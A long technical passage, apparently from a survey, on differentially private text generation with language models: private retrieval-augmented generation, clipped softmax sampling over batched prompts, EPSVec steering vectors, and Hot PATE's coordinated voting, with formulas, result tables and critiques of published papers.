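Many organisations want a model to draw on their files, not just copy the form of a few examples. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds the documents most relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. RAG is harder to protect than in-context learning because the facts needed for an answer are themselves private. In Wu and colleagues' tests, those facts were in the document or conversation that came with the question, and the private examples only showed how to respond.

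In *Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy*, Koga, Wu and colleagues (2024) retrieve 30 to 50 documents, give one to each teacher, and have the teachers vote on every token, using the same kind of selection rule as DP-OPT. At ε = 2 per token, a total privacy budget of ε = 10 allows five tokens. Asked what type of literature *The Great Gatsby* is, the system produced only "The Great Gatsby is a".

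The improved version first generates the token the model would write without any documents. If a noisy test finds that about half the teachers or more also chose that token, the system releases it without a vote. This is the sparse vector technique, where the privacy loss comes mainly from the tokens that fail the test. The technique did little for PATE's image labels, but it suits text better because most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict. On trivia questions with a small model, it raised the share of correct answers at ε = 10 from 49% to 57%. Across several models, the system mostly needed an ε of at least 10 to beat the same model without documents.

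That ε covers a single answer. The table compares it with the other methods. Because δ and dataset size vary, only large differences in ε matter.

| Method | What the private data help to produce | ε |
|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE | Labels for up to 500 texts | Under 0.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, voting | 10,000 labels | 1 |
| Wu and colleagues, keywords | Keywords for 100 short answers | 1 |
| Tang and colleagues | Four examples of up to 100 tokens | 1 |
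| DP-OPT | One instruction | 8 |
| Koga and colleagues | One answer | About 10 |

PATE can keep privacy loss low when the private data are used only to choose among a few labels or supply a few common words, but not when they are used to choose one token after another. The length of the final reply matters much less, since a model can write a long reply from a few privately selected keywords with no extra privacy loss.

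Apart from PromptPATE, the other methods in the table greatly reduce privacy loss by sampling records at random, but retrieval has to pick the most relevant ones. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026) warns that without random sampling, privacy loss can grow quickly after only a few answers. Searching a random part of the collection would reduce the loss, but would often miss relevant documents.

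Agreement is also harder to get when few documents contain the answer. Koga and colleagues used only trivia and search questions with at least 20 relevant Wikipedia articles, because they expected private methods to fail on the rest. A question about one patient's prescription has one relevant document, and differential privacy is supposed to keep that document's contents out of the answer.

### Private retrieval in 2025 and 2026

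Zhang's survey *From One Query to Many* (2026) calculates the total ε for a system that answers 100 questions at ε = 10 each. Simple addition gives ε = 1,000, and the best possible general-purpose calculation lowers this by less than 0.001. Some papers avoid the problem by assumption. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), for example, assumes that each client asks only one question.

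Recent work has lowered the privacy loss of each answer. *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the keyword method to retrieved documents, and according to Zhang it starts to beat a model without documents at an ε of about 2 per answer. *Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) uses the private documents only for tokens on which the public model seems unreliable. It estimates reliability from how the public model's probabilities change from layer to layer, so the decision does not use the private data.

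*Private-RAG* (2025) gives every document its own budget instead. The system draws on that budget only when the document is relevant enough to a question, and stops using the document once the budget runs out. This limits the total ε however many questions people ask. At a total ε of 10, the system beat a model without documents over 100 questions. But in the main experiments, each document's budget covered only one use, so the most useful documents would run out first. Zhang calculates that half of the documents relevant to 1% of questions would be used up after about 70 questions, and half of those relevant to 25% after fewer than three.

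All these guarantees cover only the answers. If the system also displays its sources, as many commercial ones do, a visitor can see that a document is in the collection, which voids the guarantee. The guarantees also usually apply to single documents. For a patient with twenty records, a document-level ε of 10 gives a much weaker general bound of 200.

The remaining approach returns to PATE's original idea of a student that never needs the private data again. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) groups the documents by topic and uses the model to write a synthetic collection from them, at a one-time ε of 10. The system then searches only the synthetic collection, so it can answer any number of questions and show its sources. Facts left out of the synthetic collection are also missing from every later answer.

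## Can random sampling of tokens supply the privacy noise?

A language model already samples its tokens at random, and under the right conditions that randomness can protect private records with no added noise. *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* uses this approach to generate its synthetic document collection. PMixED also relies on sampling, but it needs fine-tuned teachers. Since 2024, researchers have used the approach with prompts alone and generated thousands of texts instead of a handful.

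### The exponential mechanism

Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar introduced the exponential mechanism in 2007 as a private way to choose one item from a list. Each possible output r gets a score u(D, r) for how well it suits the data D. If one record can change any score by at most Δ, the mechanism picks r with probability

$$\Pr[r]=\frac{\exp\bigl(\varepsilon\,u(D,r)/2\Delta\bigr)}{\sum_{r'}\exp\bigl(\varepsilon\,u(D,r')/2\Delta\bigr)}.$$

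Removing Alice's record changes the numerator and the denominator each by a factor of at most e^{ε/2}. Even if they move in opposite directions, the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the choice satisfies DP with δ = 0.

At temperature τ, a language model picks token i with probability proportional to exp(z_i/τ), where z_i is the token's score. This rule, called softmax sampling, is the exponential mechanism with ε = 2Δ/τ, so a higher temperature gives stronger privacy but more random text. Adding independent Gumbel noise of scale τ to each score and picking the highest-scoring token gives the same distribution, so softmax sampling is still a noisy argmax.

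The difficulty is that a model's raw scores have no limits, so Δ is infinite unless the operator clips them, as *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) points out. Even if scores are clipped to between −10 and 10, replacing the one private record in a prompt could change a score by 20, so Δ would be 20. At τ = 1, each token would have ε = 40.

### Mixing in random tokens

Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*, tried to protect a single trained model without any ensemble. They mix its distribution q with the uniform distribution, which gives all V tokens the same probability. If the model's share of the mixture is w, every token has a probability of at least (1 − w)/V and at most w + (1 − w)/V. The ratio of the two limits the privacy loss, so for T tokens

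$$\varepsilon=T\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1+(V-1)\,w}{1-w}\right).$$

The model had a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. For one token at ε = 1, w would have to be 0.001%, so the output would almost always be a random token.

They tested the method on filling in missing words rather than on writing text. At ε = 60, perplexity was about 40% higher than without privacy. At ε = 50 and below, it was at least 350% higher, and they call the model unusable. By their formula, an ε of 50 covers only about five missing words.

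The guarantee is so weak because it has to allow for one record changing the model's prediction completely, which an ensemble avoids.

### Averaging scores over a batch

Amin and colleagues combine softmax sampling with an ensemble of prompts in their 2024 paper. Their method works as follows:

1. Assign each private record to one of many separate batches. A hash function, which turns a text into a fixed but random-looking number, can do this without looking at the other records.
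2. For every record in a batch, give the model a prompt that asks for a similar text.
3. At each token, shift the scores from each prompt so that the highest is c, and raise any score below −c to −c.
4. Average the clipped scores over the batch, sample a token at temperature τ, and add it to every prompt.
5. Continue until the batch has produced a set number of tokens, starting a new text whenever one ends.

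Averaging scores gives different results from averaging probabilities. In the earlier example of 1,000 teachers, "dizziness" (1% from every teacher) and a surname (100% from ten teachers) had the same average probability. Suppose c is 10 and the most likely token has a probability of 30% wherever "dizziness" has 1%. The average score is then about 6.6 for "dizziness" and −9.8 for the surname. At τ = 2, this makes "dizziness" over 3,000 times as likely to be sampled as the surname. A token gets a high average score only if most of the batch supports it, which is also what privacy requires.

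Let s be the expected batch size. Adding or removing one record changes any average score by at most c/s. Amin and colleagues do their accounting in zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), which requires the Rényi divergence to be at most ρλ at every order λ. Each sampled token has

$$\rho=\frac12\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2.$$

They report good text with c = 10, s = 250 and τ = 2, which gives ρ = 0.0002 per token. The values of ρ add up over tokens, and the total converts to ordinary DP by

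$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the total can be at most 0.0175, which allows about 87 tokens per batch. A tighter conversion in the same paper raises the limit to about 120 tokens.

### Why more batches cost nothing

Alice's record is in only one batch, so it cannot affect the text from any other. Under parallel composition, as stated in *SelPE* (2026), if several mechanisms each satisfy (ε, δ)-DP and use separate parts of the data, releasing all their outputs also satisfies (ε, δ)-DP. The 120,000 articles in AG News make 480 batches of 250, which can produce about 42,000 tokens in total at ε = 1.

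Doubling the batch size allows four times as many tokens per batch but halves the number of batches, so the total output doubles. Each token also takes twice as many predictions, so the total computation quadruples.

Each record has its own prompt, so putting all of a person's records in the same batch is a mistake, unlike in PATE. If 20 of Alice's records are in the same batch, they can move the average 20 times as far as one record could, and her ε rises from 1 to about 27. If they are in 20 different batches, her ε rises to about 4.7. The operator can keep it at 1 by putting all her records into a single prompt.

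### A problem with the published settings

Clipping also makes nonsense tokens more likely. With c = 10, every token's score is within 20 of the highest, so at τ = 2 every token is at least 1/22,000 as likely as the top token. Gemma, the model in the experiments, has 256,128 tokens, so the others together are at least 11.6 times as likely as the top token. The top token's probability is therefore at most 8%, even if it would be almost 1 for all 250 prompts without clipping.

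Text generated at that rate would be gibberish. Amin and colleagues calculated that Gaussian noise with the same privacy loss would replace a unanimous token at least 15% of the time. By the formula above, their sampling would do so at least 92% of the time.

Yet the paper reports good text at these settings. It describes the problem only for τ = 2.25, where the experiments restricted the vocabulary to the 1,024 most likely public tokens, and says the other temperatures had no such restriction. Some detail of the experiments must therefore differ from the published description. If the program clipped the scores to a wider range, the true privacy loss is higher than reported. The paper describes the code as closed-source, so outsiders cannot check this.

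### Free tokens from a public prompt

For predictable tokens, Amin and colleagues add a public prompt for the same kind of text, with no private record in it. Before generating each token, the operator adds up the absolute differences between the average private distribution and the public one. The sum is between 0 and 2, and one record can change it by at most 1/s. If the sum is below a threshold θ, the operator samples from the public distribution.

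The comparison uses private data, so it needs noise. The sparse vector technique adds Laplace noise of scale b to the threshold and 2b to each distance. Suppose ten distances in a row are below the threshold. Without Alice's record, each could be larger by up to 1/s, but raising the threshold by 1/s would give the same ten results. The noise on the threshold hides a shift of that size, and the same noisy threshold applies to the whole run, so the length of the run does not affect the privacy loss. The loss comes from the token that ends the run, after which the operator draws new noise for the threshold.

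With this test, r private tokens have a total loss of

$$\rho=r\left[\frac12\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2+\frac{2}{(sb)^2}\right],$$

and the number of public tokens does not appear in the formula. With batches of 250 and b = 0.4, the test doubles the loss per private token, so a batch can produce only about 43 of them at ε = 1. But if only one token in five has to be private, the text can be about 215 tokens long instead of 87. The test is rough, since the noise on each distance has a scale of 0.8 and the distance itself is never more than 2.

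Amin and colleagues tried this on film records in JSON, a format with strict rules for brackets, quotation marks and field names. The table shows the results at ε = 1.

| Temperature | Threshold θ | Well-formed | Correct fields | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No public test | 80.6% | 74.2% | 94 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 91.7% | 88.6% | 290 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 95.5% | 93.1% | 893 |
| 2.5 | No public test | 4.9% | 1.5% | 138 |
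| 2.5 | 1.5 | 79.3% | 72.7% | 1,178 |

The public test produces more and better records, because the brackets and field names no longer use up the privacy budget or get distorted by the high temperature. However, these measures cover only the form of the records, so a public model that could reproduce the format could do well on them without any information about the private films.

### How useful was the text?

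To train classifiers, Amin and colleagues generated 2,500 to 200,000 synthetic examples per dataset, depending on the data and ε. They also put synthetic examples in the prompt of a small GPT-3 model, which then classified real AG News articles. Its accuracy was 78.7% with 64 synthetic examples generated at ε = 1, 84.7% with 64 real examples, and 75.3% with four real examples.

Synthetic examples generated without a privacy limit did no better (77.5%), so the privacy noise does not explain the six-point gap to real examples. A larger generator hardly helped either, raising accuracy on DBpedia from 91.2% with 2 billion parameters to 91.9% with 27 billion.

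With only four examples, the method scored 75.9% and the researchers' re-implementation of Tang and colleagues' method scored 74.9%, a difference well within the spread of the results. The method's advantage comes from the number of examples. The comparison also omits examples that the model generates without private data, which accounted for all the improvement on AG News in Tang and colleagues' own tests.

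The values of ε do not include the privacy loss from searching for good settings. The experiments set δ to one over the number of records, which is higher than is usually advised. They also used shuffled batches of fixed size, although the proof assumes that each record is assigned to a batch independently of the others.

*Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* replaces the public test with a simpler rule, averaging the private and public scores at every token. This halves the sensitivity but also the private signal, just as doubling the temperature and then adding the public scores would. With four examples at ε = 1, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 63.0% on question types and fell from 84.5% to 79.9% on film directors. On DBpedia with one example, accuracy was 81.7% at ε = 1 and 77.0% at ε = 8, although the weaker privacy guarantee at ε = 8 should have helped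 if the private data were responsible for the gains.

### Putting similar records together

A batch of randomly chosen records may contain a football report, a company's results and an election story, and the average prediction then suits none of them. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) instead groups similar records into the same batch.

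Private clustering worked badly on text. One standard method found fewer than ten usable clusters when set to produce 500. The operator therefore clusters a public dataset, DBpedia, and assigns each private record to the nearest public cluster. Some clusters get very few records, so the operator counts the records in each cluster with a little noise (ε ≈ 0.1), keeps the largest clusters, and reassigns the remaining records.

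Similar records also produce similar scores, so the operator can replace the average with a median. If the middle scores for a token are 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, removing one record can move the median only slightly, so the privacy loss is small. The operator calculates the loss for each token from the gaps around the median, adds up the losses in each batch, and reports the largest batch total.

The table shows the results on AG News. MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of real ones, and the best score is 1. Scores depend heavily on the settings, so they are only comparable within one experiment. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated text.

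| Method | ε | MAUVE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 method | 10 | 0.156 | 70.4% |
| With a base model and two records per prompt | 10 | 0.633 | 85.1% |
| With clusters as well | 10 | 0.692 | 85.5% |
| With clusters and medians | 2.5, after the fact | 0.713 | 86.8% |
| Real articles | – | 0.872 | 93.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second row. A base model has not had the extra training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions, and its text is more varied. Clustering adds a smaller gain, and the median mainly lowers the reported ε.

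That lower ε of 2.5 is not directly comparable with the 10 because it is data-dependent, like PATE's figures, and also *ex post*, meaning it depends on the generated text. The operator learns it only after generation, and the next run may have a higher one. If half the prompts gave a token the highest possible score and half the lowest, removing one record could move the median by c or more, while the average would move by at most c/s. The paper does not include a way to publish the figure safely.

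### Clipping only what the private data add

Most of a score reflects grammar and general knowledge, which a public prompt also supplies. In the 2024 method, the clipping range has to be wide enough for all of this. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, clip only the difference between the private scores z_i and the public scores z_pub:

$$\bar z=z_{\text{pub}}+\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\mathrm{clip}_c\bigl(z_i-z_{\text{pub}}\bigr).$$

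On hospital discharge notes, a limit of about 1 left over 95% of these differences unchanged, while clipping the full scores required a limit of about 8. The privacy loss depends on c/s, so a limit one eighth as large allows batches one eighth as large. For T tokens, the total is

$$\rho=\frac{Tc^2}{2s^2\tau^2}.$$

InvisibleInk also excludes nonsense tokens. Sampling from the k most likely private tokens would leak information, because one record could push a token into or out of the list. After clipping, one record can change an average score by at most c/s, so the operator takes the kth highest public score, subtracts 2c/s, and allows every token whose public score is above the result. This list contains every token that any one record could bring into the top k, and it adds no privacy loss because it depends only on public scores. With k = 100, the list had only about ten extra tokens.

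InvisibleInk's guarantee holds for any data, and the operator knows ε before starting. With the 2024 method, the operator has to guess how many tokens will need private data. About a quarter of them did in Vinod and colleagues' tests. InvisibleInk also works better with a small privacy budget, because its output then approaches ordinary public text, while the 2024 method's output approaches random tokens.

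In a comparison that generated 1,000 discharge notes at ε = 10 with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, InvisibleInk reached a MAUVE score of 72.0% with seven records per batch and 75.0% with 31. The 2024 method needed 127 records per batch to reach 70.1%, and with 31 it used up its privacy budget before producing any text. Smaller batches reduce computation and allow more texts to be generated from the same data. A collection of 1,013 court cases yields about eight texts with batches of 127 and 144 with batches of seven.

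But generating notes with no private records gave 68.6%. The private data therefore added at most about six points, and at ε = 1 with seven records, the score was lower than with no private records. A likely reason is that the formula requires a small c when the batch is small. For a 500-token note at ε = 10 and τ = 1, c must be about 0.5 for a batch of seven. Even if all seven records favor the same token, they can raise its probability relative to a token they leave alone by a factor of only about 1.7. A batch of 31 can raise it by a factor of about ten.

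### The best results of 2026

The strongest results of 2026 seem to come from *EPSVec* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *EPSVec* releases one noisy summary of the private data and uses it to steer a public model, so generating individual tokens uses no further privacy budget.

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. EPSVec averages these numbers over each private text and subtracts the average for an invented text on the same subject. The difference captures features that are hard to describe in a prompt, such as style and the mix of subtopics. The operator clips the differences, averages them over 500 texts per class, and adds Gaussian noise. The operator then adds the resulting vector to the model's internal numbers at every token, which moves the output towards the private style. Everything after the release of the vector is post-processing, so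 the operator can generate any number of texts of any length without further privacy loss.

The prompt also contains two example texts. The model generates many candidates without using private data, and each private text counts as one vote for the candidate most similar to it. The operator then keeps the two candidates with the highest noisy vote counts. This selection uses ε = 0.1.

The table shows MAUVE scores at a total ε of 5.

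| Data | Records | 2024 method | With clusters (2025) | EPSVec | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 25,000 | 3.1% | 14.9% | 72.3% | 89.3% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 560,000 | 8.9% | 69.8% | 62.9% | 95.9% |
| Biology abstracts | 25,000 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 62.2% | 96.6% |
| Reviews of research papers | 11,000 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 33.0% | 95.8% |

The sampling methods did badly on the three smaller datasets partly because they ran out of budget before producing the 2,000 texts the test required. On Yelp, where data were plentiful, clustering did better and also produced a better classifier, with 91.3% accuracy compared with 83.8% for EPSVec. At ε = 3, however, clustering produced no text, while EPSVec's scores hardly fell.

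Private data made a much larger difference here than in InvisibleInk's tests. On IMDb, the base model scored 19.2% without private data, 28.6% with the two chosen examples, and 67.8% with both the examples and the vector, at ε = 3.

The comparison with rivals is less certain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and InvisibleInk's MAUVE score was below 1% on all four datasets, although it had been above 70% in its own paper. They ran it with an instruction-tuned model, which also lowered EPSVec's score on IMDb from 72.3% to 8.4%. Text with a low MAUVE score can still be useful, since InvisibleInk's biology abstracts trained a classifier to 86.3% accuracy, close to EPSVec's 86.0%. EPSVec also used a second model to discard poor texts, which is easy when each new text adds no privacy loss.

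Sampling remains useful when the output has to follow particular private records, because a single vector can carry style and themes but not the contents of a document. One such task is rewriting a document without revealing marked words such as names. In *DP-Fusion* (2026), Thareja, Nakov and colleagues limit how much the marked words can affect the output, and they report one sixth of the perplexity of related methods. Their guarantee covers only the marked words, whereas PATE's covers everything in a record.

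## Can teachers agree without making the text less varied?

Unlike the sampling methods in the previous section, *Hot PATE* keeps PATE's vote, but it changes how each teacher picks the token it votes for. Cohen and colleagues first posted the paper in 2023 and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The name refers to temperature. Ordinary PATE is "cold" because it suits tasks with one right answer, where a model can run at a low temperature, whereas Hot PATE is for tasks with many good answers.

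### What an ensemble should pass on

Averaging gives the same score to "dizziness", if 1,000 teachers each assign it a probability of 1%, as to a surname that only ten of those teachers are certain of. Cohen and colleagues use this difference in the number of teachers supporting a word to define diversity preservation.

Let n be the number of teachers, p_j^(i) the probability that teacher i gives to token j, and P_j the probability that the ensemble releases j. Let m_j(q) be the number of teachers that give j a probability of at least q. The ensemble preserves diversity, with parameters τ, β and γ, if two conditions hold for every token j and every q:

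$$\text{Transfer:}\quad m_j(q)\ge\tau\;\Longrightarrow\;P_j\ge\beta\,\frac{m_j(q)}{n}\,q$$

$$\text{Relevance:}\quad P_j\le\gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_j^{(i)}$$

The transfer condition requires any token that at least τ teachers support to keep a fair share of its probability, however small. The relevance condition prevents any token from appearing much more often than the teachers' average implies.

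With τ = 500, the ensemble must release "dizziness" with a probability of at least β × 1%. It can leave out the surname completely, because only ten teachers support it. The definition also lets the ensemble return nothing when no token has enough support.

Cohen and colleagues compare ways of voting using a simple stand-in for the privacy guarantee, a threshold of T votes that a token must reach before the ensemble releases it. A higher threshold means stronger privacy because the operator can add more noise without losing the token, and T is roughly proportional to 1/ε. The threshold alone does not provide differential privacy. If a token has exactly T votes and one comes from Alice's teacher, removing her record could make the token disappear, so a real system also needs noise.

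### Sharing the random numbers

Making teachers agree is easy if variety does not matter. For example, if each teacher voted for whichever of its ten most likely tokens came last in the vocabulary, identical teachers would always agree, but they would pick the same token every time. Hot PATE instead draws a new tie-breaking rule at random for each token and gives all the teachers the same rule. This technique, coordinated sampling, goes back to survey statisticians of the early 1970s, who wanted samples to stay stable when the population changed a little.

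The procedure for each token of the text is:

1. For every token j in the vocabulary, draw one number u_j from the exponential distribution with mean 1. All the teachers use the same numbers.
2. Each teacher votes for the token with the largest p_j/u_j, where p_j is its own probability for that token.
3. Count the votes and choose a token with a differentially private voting rule.
4. Add the released token to every teacher's text and draw new numbers.

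Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the shared numbers are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Dividing each probability by its shared number gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.11, so every teacher with these probabilities votes for the second token, which has the largest ratio. This is equivalent to the Gumbel version of softmax sampling in the previous section, because −ln u_j has a Gumbel distribution. If each teacher drew its own numbers, the votes would be ordinary independent samples.

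If 1,000 identical teachers draw independently from ten equally likely tokens, each token gets about 100 votes. Suppose the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 37 votes, the earlier estimate for a 200-token passage at ε = 3, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The largest noise draw is then about 157 votes, so a token that no teacher chose would win about half the time. With coordinated draws, one of the ten tokens gets all 1,000 votes, and noise of this size practically never changes the winner. Each of the ten is equally likely to be that token, so the text is as varied as a single teacher's.

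By the same estimate, the ensemble needs about 1,500 teachers when ten tokens are suitable at each step, and 11,000 when 100 are. If the teachers are identical and coordinate their draws, about 250 are enough in both cases.

### Why the votes stay faithful and private

Each vote still follows its teacher's distribution. Choosing the largest p_j/u_j is the same as choosing the smallest t_j = u_j/p_j, and the proof takes three steps:

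1. An exponential number u_j exceeds x with probability e^{−x}, so t_j exceeds t with probability e^{−p_j t}.
2. The numbers are independent and the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p_j, so all the other values exceed t with probability e^{−(1−p_j)t}.
3. The density of t_j is p_j e^{−p_j t}. The probability that token j has the smallest value is therefore

$$\int_0^\infty p_j e^{-p_j t}\,e^{-(1-p_j)t}\,dt=p_j\int_0^\infty e^{-t}\,dt=p_j.$$

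Each token therefore gets the same number of votes on average as with independent draws, which is ten for "dizziness". But if the 1,000 teachers are identical, coordination gives "dizziness" all 1,000 votes one time in a hundred and none otherwise. The surname gets ten votes every time, so a threshold can now separate the two.

The shared numbers do not depend on the private data, so the operator could publish them. Once they are fixed, each teacher's vote depends only on that teacher's distribution, so Alice's record can still change only one vote. Any noisy voting rule therefore has the same privacy guarantee as in ordinary PATE. This holds for every possible set of shared numbers, so it also holds when they are random.

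### When the teachers differ

Real teachers are trained on different records. Suppose each of 1,000 teachers assigns 5% probability to each of the same ten tokens and the remaining 50% to a surname that appears only in its records. If each teacher samples its vote independently, each shared token gets about 50 votes.

With coordinated draws, all the teachers rank the ten shared tokens in the same order. Let t be the smallest value among those tokens. A teacher votes for the token with that value unless the teacher's own surname has a smaller one, so the probability of a vote for the shared token is e^{−t/2}. The probability that t exceeds x is e^{−x/2}, so the share of teachers voting for the token is uniform between 0 and 1. The leading shared token is therefore about equally likely to get any number of votes from 0 to 1,000. It gets more than 500 half the time, while no surname gets more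 than one.

If the shared tokens together had only 10% of the probability, one of them would still get more than 500 votes about 7% of the time. The rest of the time, the ensemble would return nothing. It could then try again with new numbers or take the token from a public model.

For two teachers with distributions p and q, Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, calculate the exact probability of a matching vote:

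$$\Pr[\text{same vote}]=\sum_{j:\,p_j,q_j>0}\frac{1}{\sum_i\max(p_i/p_j,\;q_i/q_j)}\;\ge\;\frac{1-d}{1+d}.$$

Here d is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two teachers' probabilities. The lower bound depends only on how much the teachers differ, not on how many tokens they spread their probability over.

Cohen and colleagues give (1 − d)/(1 + d) as the exact probability that two teachers agree, but it is a lower bound, and teachers using their method can agree more often. For example, if one teacher splits its probability evenly between two tokens and another splits it evenly among those two and one other token, d is 1/3 and the bound is 1/2, but the teachers agree two thirds of the time.

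*Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2016) proves that no method based only on shared random numbers can guarantee more agreement than this bound. In a short example from Daliri and colleagues, three teachers each split their probability evenly between two of three tokens, and each leaves out a different one. All three can never pick the same token, so at most one pair can agree on any draw. At least one pair therefore agrees at most a third of the time, which equals the bound for d = 1/2.

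The operator could get more agreement by comparing the teachers' distributions before the vote. But then Alice's teacher could influence other teachers' votes, so her record could change more than one vote.

Coordination helps only with variety within each teacher's distribution. Suppose 1,000 teachers are each certain of one token, with 100 teachers for each of ten tokens. Each token gets 100 votes even if the teachers share random numbers. This can happen when each prompt contains the records of only one or a few people. Cohen and colleagues suspect that differences in wording mostly appear within each teacher's distribution, because every teacher uses the same underlying model, which already knows the alternatives.

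### How much support a token needs

Cohen and colleagues propose two voting rules. The first is for records split at random among the teachers, so most teachers should have learned the same general patterns. The ensemble releases the token with the highest noisy count if that count is safely above half the votes, and otherwise returns nothing. Releasing only that token no longer suppresses variety, because the winning token changes with the shared numbers.

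When each teacher holds different people's records, only a small group of teachers may support a useful token. The second rule puts each token on a list with a probability equal to its share of the votes. It then privately removes tokens with too few votes and releases one of the rest at random.

The support that these rules need depends on

$$L=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac1\delta .$$

Both rules satisfy (ε, δ)-DP for each token. The first preserves diversity with τ = 0.6n if there are more than 30L teachers. The second does so with τ = 4L. For one token at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, L is about 14, so the first rule needs at least 415 teachers, while the second can output any token that about 55 teachers support.

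The main step in the proof is a bound on large vote counts. If m teachers each give a token a probability of at least q, it gets m/2 or more votes with a probability of at least 0.34q. A small q makes such a count rare but does not make it smaller. (The published proof wrongly assumes that positively correlated votes are at least as likely as independent ones to reach a given count. A simple averaging argument avoids this assumption and gives about 0.3q, so the conclusion hardly changes.)

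The theorem guarantees much less variety than the method produces with identical teachers. For the second rule, β is about 0.04, so if every teacher gives a token a probability of 10%, the theorem guarantees only that the token appears at least 0.4% of the time.

The required support also grows with the length of the text. For 200 tokens at a total ε of 3 and δ of 10⁻⁶, advanced composition leaves about ε = 0.036 per token, which makes L about 550. The first rule would then need at least 16,500 teachers, and the second would need about 2,200 teachers to support each token. These figures are cautious because the theorem allows for the worst case, but they show that privacy loss still grows with length even though coordination removes the extra loss from variety.

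### Tests on instructions and edible numbers

In one experiment, the 512 teachers described earlier wrote new chatbot instructions. Each teacher was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and its prompt contained instructions from Dolly, a public collection.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the aim with a question about the meaning of "chichumacha", an invented word that appears in one private record. Given the opening "What does the word 'ch", the ensemble should be able to continue with "ew" or "ess", for "chew" or "chess", but not reproduce the invented word. Any output should be traceable to several records or to the public model.

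When there were many good continuations, the leading token often had less than 20% of the votes with independent draws, and the best of ten attempts was hardly better than a single attempt. With coordinated draws, the leading token consistently had about 60% or more of the votes on the first attempt and over 90% in the best of ten. Cohen and colleagues estimate that independent voting would need more than four times as many teachers just to produce an instruction.

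The leader also consistently led the runner-up by more than 40% of the votes. With leads that wide, the accounting rule described earlier would let the operator generate long texts without many more teachers. But these leads come from votes on a few partly written instructions, and a long text could include many closer votes.

The other experiment, described earlier, used 10,000 prompts that all listed the same 20 or 100 three-digit numbers. Llama 3 8B had to name a number that was edible on an imaginary planet. Each prompt also listed one extra number, which counted as private and appeared as the extra number in only about a dozen prompts.

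Cohen and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of votes with each method and measured how many votes went to tokens above various thresholds. The table shows the highest threshold at which each method kept a given share of the votes.

| Numbers in every prompt | Share of votes kept | Independent draws | Coordinated draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 20% | 250 | 2,000 |

With 100 shared numbers, no token passed a threshold above 400 when teachers drew independently. When they coordinated their draws, some token passed a threshold of about 3,000 in roughly 10% of attempts. Coordination allowed a threshold eight times as high. If the noise could grow by the same factor, the operator could release 64 times as many tokens for the same ε, because the privacy loss of a Gaussian vote falls with the square of the noise.

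Coordinated votes were also more varied. The model treated other numbers as possibly edible too, giving more than a quarter of its probability to three-digit numbers outside the shared list. Independent voting lost all of these numbers at quite low thresholds, while coordinated voting kept some of them.

When teachers coordinated their votes, the share of votes kept closely matched the part of the average distribution that enough teachers supported. The rest was lost because the teachers differed, so a better way of drawing votes probably could not have recovered much of it.

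### From thresholds to finished text

Both experiments count votes without adding privacy noise, and neither reports an ε for a finished text. They also measure one token at a time, so they do not show whether a whole collection of synthetic records would resemble the real one.

Variety needs to be tested separately, as Amin and colleagues found with Yelp reviews. Even without any privacy limit, synthetic reviews from their 2024 sampling method had a MAUVE score of only 0.13, compared with 0.87 for real reviews. Yet a classifier trained on the synthetic reviews was 89% accurate, so testing only usefulness would have missed most of the loss of variety. The base model, longer prompts and clustering described in the previous section raised the score to 0.65. A coordinated ensemble could have the same problem if its teachers' records concern different subjects.

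For longer texts, Cohen and colleagues use a tighter accounting method from *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023). At each step, the system sometimes returns a special marker instead of its answer. The probability of a marker is at most one third, and it falls towards zero when one result, either a token or a failure, is nearly certain. The total privacy loss depends on the number of markers, so near-unanimous votes and attempts that are almost certain to fail add very little to it.

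In simulations with partly shared distributions like those above, this method allowed at least about

$$\frac{0.005\,n^2}{2\ln(1/\delta_0)}$$

tokens at a total ε of 1, where δ₀ is the allowance for each vote. With δ₀ = 10⁻⁹, that is about 120 tokens from 1,000 teachers and 12,000 from 10,000 teachers. Failed attempts do not count towards these totals, so the operator can afford to retry.

Ponomareva and colleagues list Hot PATE's guarantee as data-dependent. With target charging, however, the operator can set the number of markers in advance and stop generating text when the system reaches that number. The value of ε then holds for any dataset, and only the amount of text generated depends on how well the teachers agree.

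No accounting method can make a rare detail safe to release. Hot PATE can pass on the payroll department's telephone extension if hundreds of teachers have read emails that give it, even if the public model has never seen it. But if only three teachers have read about a patient's unusual reaction to a drug, the reaction will get too few votes to be released at any useful level of privacy, even if it is exactly what a medical researcher wants to find.

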